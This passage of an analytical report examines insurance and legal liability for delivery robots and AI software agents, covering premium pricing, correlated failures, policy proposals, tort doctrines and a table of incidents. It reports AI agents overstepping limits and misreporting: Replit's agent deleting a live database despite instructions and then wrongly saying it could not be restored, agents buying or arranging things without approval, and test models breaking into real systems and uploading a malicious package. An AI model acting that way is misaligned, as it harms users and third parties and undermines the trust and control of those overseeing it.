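| 1,000 robot-years | 5 | $308 | $647 |
| 10,000 robot-years | 50 | $308 | $389 |

An insurer with records from only 200 robot-years could charge $308 and risk a large loss, or charge $1,460 and lose the customer to a rival with a lower price. Even 10,000 robot-years of records may not be enough to set the right price, because the operator could have changed the software halfway through. Wang Guojun, an insurance professor in Beijing, told EHangzhou that a lack of data on accident frequency, the size of losses and repair costs was a key obstacle to pricing insurance for humanoid robots.

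The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent. Premiums for a fleet of 1,000 robots would total about $308,000 a year, and the robots would cause five injuries a year on average. If the injuries were independent, the chance of more than 12 injuries in a year would be about 0.2%, so the insurer could plan for a bad year.

Suppose that a faulty update makes the whole fleet misjudge kerbs, and 50 people are hurt before the operator withdraws it. The claims come to $2 million, about six and a half times the fleet's annual premium. If this happened to a fleet once a century, it would add $20 to the expected yearly cost of each robot and about $31 to its premium. The customer could easily afford that, but the insurer would find it hard to have the $2 million ready.

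Insuring many fleets normally solves this. With 40 such fleets, each running its own software, the insurer would collect about $12.3 million a year and face about one faulty update every two and a half years. But if all 40 used the same navigation model, one fault could produce $80 million in claims within days. PYMNTS cites a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that a flaw in a widely used model can affect every business running it, while a hurricane affects only the area it hits.

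If a faulty update injured 50 people, with losses of $40,000 each, there would also be a dispute over the policy's limits. A policy that pays up to $1 million per accident and $2million a year would cover every injury in full if each counted as a separate accident. If a court treated the update as a single accident, the insurer would owe only $1 million, or $20,000 per person. American courts often look to the underlying cause when they count accidents, which would favour the insurer here.

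### Are insurers regulating by withdrawal?

Allen, writing for CSIS, argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in American business, and that they now regulate "by withdrawal". Most, he says, are seeking the right to refuse cover for AI instead of telling customers what they must do to get it. In the past, insurers made dangerous technologies safer by attaching conditions to cover. Fire insurers founded the body that writes model fire codes, and car insurers paid for the institute that crash-tests cars. Allen thinks refusing cover could slow the use of AI more than legislation would, since many businesses cannot operate uninsured.

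The argument would apply well to delivery robots. An insurer could demand rear sensors, a speed limit near corners and a tested way of stopping the fleet, and charge less to operators that complied. An insurer that excludes the robots has no such influence. But there is little evidence that insurers are excluding robots. Axis and others sell the cover, and CSIS itself reports that cover for injury and property damage caused by AI remains available under general and product liability policies.

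An October 2025 report on generative AI from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, includes a chart that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and calls the chart a picture of insurers' retreat from covering AI. The count overstates the retreat, because many of the combinations were never plausible. Nobody expects employment insurance to pay for patent infringement, for example. The chart is also adapted from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon, so it can't show the effect of exclusions that became available in 2026.

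CSIS's account of why AI is hard to insure needs a correction too. The Geneva Association, an industry body, rated generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk that the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Generative AI failed on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (the customer knows far more about the risk than the insurer does). Five other criteria were under strain, and one posed little difficulty. CSIS reports these ratings correctly in a later section of its paper, but the opening findings list loss frequency instead of average loss and describe all six remaining criteria as at risk. The Geneva Association's own summary confirms the later version.

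The mistake matters because the Geneva Association expects claims to become frequent enough to study in the medium term, so the current shortage of claims may be temporary. The association also calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion, which is weaker than CSIS's statement that generative AI "fails outright".

The ratings are better still for robots. The Geneva Association considers traditional AI, meaning systems with a narrow task and defined limits, relatively insurable. A delivery robot with a trained detector and fixed rules fits that description. The injuries it causes are mostly of kinds that insurers have priced for decades, such as broken wrists and hips. The operator still knows more than the insurer because it holds the logs, but the insurer can make access to them a condition of cover.

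### CSIS's proposals and the objections

CSIS makes four proposals:

- A national database of AI incidents, with voluntary anonymous reports for routine failures and compulsory reports for severe ones.
- A working group of state and federal officials to recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave and make insurers state whether each policy covers AI.
- A federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after insurers and a fund financed by the industry had paid.
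- Licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against agreed standards, so that insurers need not rely on a customer's word.

The database would help robot insurers most if it also recorded hours or miles of use, because a list of incidents alone does not show how often they happen. CSIS suggests that the working group consider keeping bodily injury out of the exclusions, which would protect a pedestrian whatever software the robot ran.

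Delivery robots do little to justify a federal backstop for insurers. Under one industry outline cited by CSIS, private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million in losses. At $2 million per faulty fleet, 250 fleets would have to fail together to reach that amount. Humanoids in millions of homes could change this calculation, particularly if they shared one model.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyberattacks. The new robot policies are limited evidence for this view, since none is publicly known to have paid an injured person. CSIS replies that better data and checking would bring such a market sooner.

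Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff question whether insurers make good regulators. In their study of cyber insurance, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and routinely reimbursed ransoms. Robot insurers might do the same while chasing a new market. CSIS accepts this history and sees it as a reason to set up the database and the bodies that do the checking early. Schwarcz and Wolff also want the reporting of incident data to be compulsory.

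Gabriel Weil objects to the private checkers because a developer that chooses and pays its own checker can pick a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that checkers would need a public licence and that their staff could not hold shares in the companies they check. Those rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a checker that fails too many robots could still lose its customers. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, also paid for the CSIS paper.

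An Ohio bill that CSIS treats as a model would create a presumption that a developer is not liable for the kinds of harm a licensed body had checked for. To overcome it, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the licensed body or concealed a serious risk. If such a law covered delivery robots, a certificate might make an operator cheaper to insure largely because people hit by its robots would find it harder to win their claims.

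Even a well-informed insurer has little reason to prevent harm that never leads to a claim. In Pittsburgh, a robot waiting on a ramp left Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, stuck in the road. If such incidents produce no claims, a premium based on claims would not rise however often they happened, so the city would still have to make any rule against robots waiting on ramps.

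## Will liability for software agents develop in the same way?

A software agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files, without needing approval for each step. If one causes a physical injury, courts will probably treat the case much like a robot accident. But most mistakes by software agents cause only lost money or time, and many of the people affected have accepted terms that make them bear the loss, so robot cases are a weaker guide to those disputes.

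### A broken wrist and a deleted database

Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist, and a supplier's software agent deletes a small firm's customer records. Each accident costs the victim $40,000. The pedestrian can sue for negligence, but the firm may not be able to, because under the economic loss rule American courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

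The US Supreme Court applied an early version of the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims for purely financial losses, in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The company recovered nothing from the dock because the propeller belonged to someone else. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. Courts worry that such claims would have no clear limit. A software agent that deletes one supplier's orders could delay hundreds of other companies, and each could trace some lost revenue to the same mistake.

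The firm could argue that its records were property, which would make the deletion property damage. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal judge held that a computer system that lost its programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. The EU's new product liability directive would not help the firm, because it covers destroyed data only if nobody used it professionally.

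The economic loss rule has exceptions, including one for people who relied on false information given carelessly. Some agents will also cause physical harm. If an agent cancels an elderly man's medicine order and he ends up in hospital, he has the same kind of claim as the pedestrian.

### What the user has agreed to

Unlike the pedestrian, an agent's user has normally accepted terms of service. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that work through accounts their users connect. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what Dots do and share on their behalf, and for the transactions they make. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", and take payment errors to their bank or card company.

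The duty of oversight is hard to reconcile with the product. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots as "always-on agents", each with its own computer. Users can set rules for them, and a separate check runs before they act. A user who reviewed every step would gain little from having an agent, but one who doesn't is in much the same position as a remote operator responsible for 20 robots at once.

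ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, lets Dots AI agents buy things, but the user sees the items and the total, chooses the card and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. While the approval step remains, OpenAI can answer most complaints by pointing out that the user saw and accepted the order.

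Removing that step would expose a gap that Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, illustrates with an example. An agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for a card dispute do not clearly apply. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but a charge probably counts as authorised if the cardholder gave the agent the card.

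Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants the industry to settle in advance who bears such losses, for instance by asking who could have prevented them most cheaply. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. That rule was easy to apply because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader. It is much harder to tell whether a user's instruction was vague or the agent misread it.

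Meta has taken a similar approach to OpenAI on at least one service, Moltbook, its social network for AI agents. Users there accept sole responsibility for their agents, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Meta's general terms limit its liability to a user to $100 or the amount the user paid it in the past year, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*. The terms for Muse, Meta's personal agent, may differ, but if that limit applied, someone who had paid nothing and lost $2,000 on the wrong flights could recover at most $100.

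In the UK, regulators and statutes probably limit what a company can put in its terms for a software agent. Meta revised its terms for Muse in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the consumer regulator, before launching it there in November 2026. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) notes that the regulator did not detail the changes. A company's terms also cannot remove its statutory duties. The *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, holds Meta responsible for making Muse comply with data protection law.

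A business that uses an agent to deal with its own customers is less able to shift the blame. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the CMA told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, even if another company designed or supplied the agents.

None of these terms bind someone who hasn't agreed to them. In September 2026, Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb, a Facebook user in Toronto, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup. Robb had turned on a setting that let Muse answer messages, but he expected to approve any visit, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). Robb was out when the buyer arrived, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. The buyer hadn't accepted any terms that made him responsible for what Robb's agent did, but a wasted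 trip is hardly worth a claim.

### Finding the right defendant

A delivery robot has a physical body and location, and often a label with a company's name. A software agent may be one of thousands of copies of the same model running in several countries, and a copy that makes a mistake may stop running seconds later. The victim might see only that some account placed an order or changed a file. In a paper abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that the law has always reached nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, through human officeholders who can be questioned and replaced. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that position.

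Once the victim has found the company, the evidence could be better than in a robot case. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that designers can make agents keep detailed records of everything they do. An expert with access to the same version of the agent could also rerun the task 1,000 times. If the agent deleted the files in 12 of those runs, the expert would have good evidence of a design problem without paying for staged collisions. However, the company holds the records, as Starship does with its video, and can replace that version of the agent.

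Starship builds its robots, runs them and employs the people who watch them, whereas a software agent commonly involves a model maker, a second company that builds the agent on that model, and a user who gives it access and instructions. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem.

When several companies help supply an agent, contracts and the economic loss rule can leave the victim with most of the loss. Suppose an agent destroys $40,000 worth of records belonging to the firm using it, and a jury would put 20% of the fault on the model maker, 50% on the agent builder and 30% on the firm. A pedestrian with the same loss and share of fault could expect $28,000 from the two companies. The firm might get $100 from the agent builder, if its contract had a limit like Meta's, and nothing from the model maker. Large customers can negotiate better limits, but small firms usually accept the standard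 ones.

### Who has paid so far

Six disputes and incidents from 2024 to 2026 give some idea of what happens in practice.

| Case | What went wrong | Who paid or apologised | Court decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | Chatbot misdescribed a discount | Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 | Yes, from a small-claims tribunal |
| OpenAI's Operator, February 2025 | Agent bought eggs without approval | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had failed | None known |
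| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a live database | Chief executive apologised and offered a refund | None known |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from November 2025 | Agent shopped on Amazon without Amazon's consent | No payment known | Temporary order, which an appeals court put on hold |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Models entered outside systems | Anthropic published an account; no payment known | None known |
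| Muse, September 2026 | Agent arranged an unexpected pickup | Meta said it was investigating | None known |

The only final decision in the table concerns a chatbot that gave information but took no action. The British Columbia tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, one of the exceptions that allow a claim for purely financial loss. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Jake Moffatt had no reason to doubt one part of the airline's website more than another. Such rulings do not bind other courts. *Moffatt* also concerned a company's duty to its customer, so it is good evidence that a shop is liable for its own agent but weak evidence that OpenAI must pay when a Dot buys the wrong thing.

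Replit's coding agent deleted a database with records on more than 1,200 executives while Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying it out. He had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. Robot makers have also fixed problems without a court order, but Replit had to explain itself in public because Lemkin had been posting about the experiment online. A customer with no following might have got the refund but no public explanation.

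Disputes over purchases by software agents have been either too small for court or about other issues. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including delivery. Amazon's suit against Perplexity will not settle who pays for an unwanted order, because it concerns whether an agent may enter customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

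Anthropic's case most resembles a robot hitting a stranger. In September 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, published an account of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted signs that the systems were real.

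The owners of those systems had no contract that covered the tests, and connecting a hacking test to the internet looks like ordinary carelessness. But the owners might still struggle to win in the United States. The main federal computer intrusion statute applies to intentional access without permission, and Anthropic's staff thought that the models were in a closed environment. A negligence claim for the cost of investigating and cleaning up could run into the economic loss rule, which limits recovery for purely financial losses, so someone with a minor physical injury might have an easier case.

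### Will courts manage with the rules they have?

The most conservative forecast is that courts will extend existing rules case by case, as they did for cars. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court needed no special law on cars to let a driver injured by a defective wheel sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Contract law has already adapted to software in a similar way. Under a Connecticut statute, electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did, so a user probably cannot cancel a purchase just because she never saw it.

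Other recent decisions fit this forecast. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which could make it their agent under existing law. In 2025 another federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed after a boy's suicide. California's ban on blaming the AI also fits, since it removes one defense and otherwise leaves the ordinary rules in place.

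Courts, however, can extend rules only in the cases that reach them. The companies in the chatbot case settled, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. Many agent disputes will be too small to litigate, and arbitration clauses will keep others private. Delivery robots have been on pavements for about a decade, yet no court has published a judgment on who pays for an injury. Even if case-by-case development is the most likely path for agents, it could leave users without clear rules for years.

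### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many laws make liability depend on what someone intended or knew, a requirement that rarely matters in robot accidents. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape those laws by using a program in place of an employee.

They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ignore intention and ask whether the program's conduct met an objective standard, such as reasonable care. In either case, the people and companies that design, supply or use the program are responsible. Replacing a human with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty. If an agent manages a client's savings, for example, the company that deploys it owes the client the same loyalty and care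 that a human adviser would.

For Anthropic's intrusions, this approach would shift attention from what the models or staff intended to whether the company took reasonable care to isolate the tests. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a similar position. It proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

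Under an objective standard, somebody must still decide what a careful company would have done, which is hard when the technology is new. In one suit that Ayres and Balkin cite, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable company would be. The court also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors, although Ayres and Balkin argue that a warning does not excuse careless design. The journalist had not believed the statement, so a claimant with real losses might do better.

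Another weakness is that negligence cases usually examine how someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on others. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a company ran the usual safety tests on its agent, but not whether the company should have released a system that nobody fully understands.

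### Making the maker pay

Strict liability would avoid that question. Abraham and Rabin (2019) designed such a system for self-driving cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They argue that rules about careless drivers and defective parts will become obsolete once vehicles drive themselves, so manufacturers should compensate accident victims without proof of carelessness or a defect. A Cato Institute article proposes extending manufacturer liability to every car on public roads, on the grounds that manufacturers are best placed to reduce the cost of accidents and insure against it.

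That reasoning applies well to software agents. A user sees one deleted file, while the maker can see the same failure across thousands of accounts and correct it for everyone. The maker can also spread the cost of damage through its prices. If an agent does an average of $3 worth of damage per user per year, the maker could pay every valid claim by adding 25 cents to the monthly subscription, not counting administrative costs.

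In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil concentrates on the most advanced AI systems. The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil would extend it to the development of these systems. He would also allow punitive damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. He discusses compulsory liability insurance too, which would need legislation.

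Anthropic's intrusions look like the kind of warning that Weil has in mind. They also show that his plan depends on victims who know what happened and have a loss that a court will recognise. He explains that if 1,000 small accidents occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If the largest insurable loss is $1 billion, they can cover a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If only one accident in ten leads to a judgment, that figure falls to $100 billion.

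The legal category fits everyday agents badly because courts normally reserve it for uncommon activities and physical harm. It would not obviously help someone whose agent booked the wrong flights. The AI policy writers van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees but accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with long chains of causes or fund safety research that benefits every company.

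Many scholars favour strict liability because they expect AI's opacity to make carelessness or a defect almost impossible to prove. The most serious economic objection comes from Geistfeld (2026), who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, a paper summarised on the institute's adviser site. He argues that most injured people already have health insurance. If makers must also insure against the same medical bills, customers pay for cover twice, through their health premiums and through higher prices.

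Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that strict liability makes AI companies pay an extra $30 million a year for medical bills that health insurers already cover. If expenses and profit take 35% of a liability premium, the companies need cover costing:

$30 million / 0.65 ≈ $46 million

Customers get $30 million of this back, either as double payment or as lower health premiums if their insurers reclaim the money. The other $16 million pays for running the second layer. On these figures alone, strict liability would have to prevent at least $16 million in injuries a year to leave customers better off.

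This argument is good for robots that physically injure people. It is much weaker for software agents, because few people have insurance that pays when an agent deletes their files or buys the wrong tickets, so there is little cover to duplicate. Strict liability may therefore make more economic sense for the financial losses that agents cause, which the traditional rules exclude, than for the physical injuries that those rules include.

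### Agency law as a guide

Under agency law, which has long applied to human agents, a person who appoints an agent to act for them, called the principal, is bound by what the agent does within their authority. The agent owes the principal loyalty. Kolt uses these ideas to identify what can go wrong with AI agents: the user knows less than the agent does, the instructions leave too much open, or the agent serves someone else's interests.

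In the Muse case, Robb let Muse answer messages in his name, so the buyer could reasonably believe that Robb had agreed to the visit. Agency law would probably hold Robb to that arrangement with the buyer. Meta was still investigating whether Muse had gone beyond Robb's permission when *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported the case. Robb could claim against a human assistant who had gone too far, but Muse has no money and is not a legal person. He would have to claim against Meta, and agency law has no rule that puts Meta in Muse's place.

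An agent's loyalty to its user may become a bigger problem. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now, but an agent whose maker earned money from merchants could steer its user towards them. The user would struggle to notice, since every product the agent suggested might be acceptable.

Kolt explicitly does not propose applying agency law directly to AI, and he identifies several ways it would fail. A principal is generally less liable for an agent it does not control, so a company could reduce its liability by supervising its AI less. The law also limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may work poorly for unpredictable systems. It holds specialists to a higher standard, which could discourage the richest developers from building specialised agents and leave that work to companies with fewer resources for safety. Kolt would instead hold responsible whoever was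 best able to prevent the harm and can pay for it. That would often be the maker, so in practice his approach could resemble enterprise liability.

The main objection is that a guide with so many exceptions does not decide many cases. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also argues against applying agency law directly and treats it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which is useful to a designer but less useful to a judge. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that these proposals depend heavily on the common law of countries such as the United States and Britain. Companies also offer the same agents in countries with different legal traditions.

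### What agent insurers sell

General liability insurance is a poor fit for most losses caused by software agents, even without an AI exclusion, because the standard American form does not count electronic data as tangible property. A software company would normally claim on its professional liability policy, which can cover clients' financial losses, or on its cyber policy.

Some insurers now sell more specific cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy at Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Armilla gave the Financial Times the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. If an agent with 95% accuracy handled 1,000 orders a month, the business could expect 50 wrong orders, and the policy would pay nothing for them. The business could claim only if the number rose well above 50. A customer with a wrong order would lose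 the same amount whether or not the business could claim.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, tests software agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained this insurance. Combining testing with insurance is closer to what fire insurers once did for buildings, but the company has the same incentive as other private checkers to pass its customers.

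These policies are for businesses, so a Dots user with the wrong flights would have to try the airline, the card company or perhaps a travel insurer.

### Which lessons carry over?

For software agents, the most useful lessons from robots are about evidence. If a user complains late, the company may have already deleted the agent's logs. Counts of databases deleted by agents will also mean little without a measure of exposure, such as the number of databases that agents have handled. As with robots, blame can fall on the nearest human, and OpenAI's terms place it on the user in advance.

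Other lessons from robots do not apply to software agents. Cities can refuse a permit to a robot on their pavements, but not to a program running in another country. Health and workers' compensation insurers have a reason to pursue whoever caused an injury, but nobody has a similar interest when an agent ruins a family's holiday. A regulator can recall a battery with a public notice, but no American regulator has a general power to recall a faulty agent. Robots mainly injure people near them, while a single flaw in an agent can affect every user on the same day. Class actions may therefore suit the small losses that agents cause, as they suit claims over leaked images, unless the terms of service forbid them.

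Extending existing rules seems the most likely outcome for the next few years, mainly because it requires no new legislation. The forecasts overlap, since a court could apply an objective standard while borrowing from agency law. The table gives an observation that would count against each forecast.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Courts extend existing rules case by case | Congress or several large states create a separate compensation scheme for agents before appeal courts have decided many cases |
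| Courts judge agents by objective standards | Companies repeatedly win because their agent had no intention, in cases where an employee's identical act would have made them liable |
| Makers bear strict or enterprise liability | By 2031, courts have decided hundreds of claims and makers still pay only when someone proves carelessness or a defect |
| Agency law serves as a guide | Courts settle disputes from the contract or product law alone, without asking what the user authorised or who was supervising |
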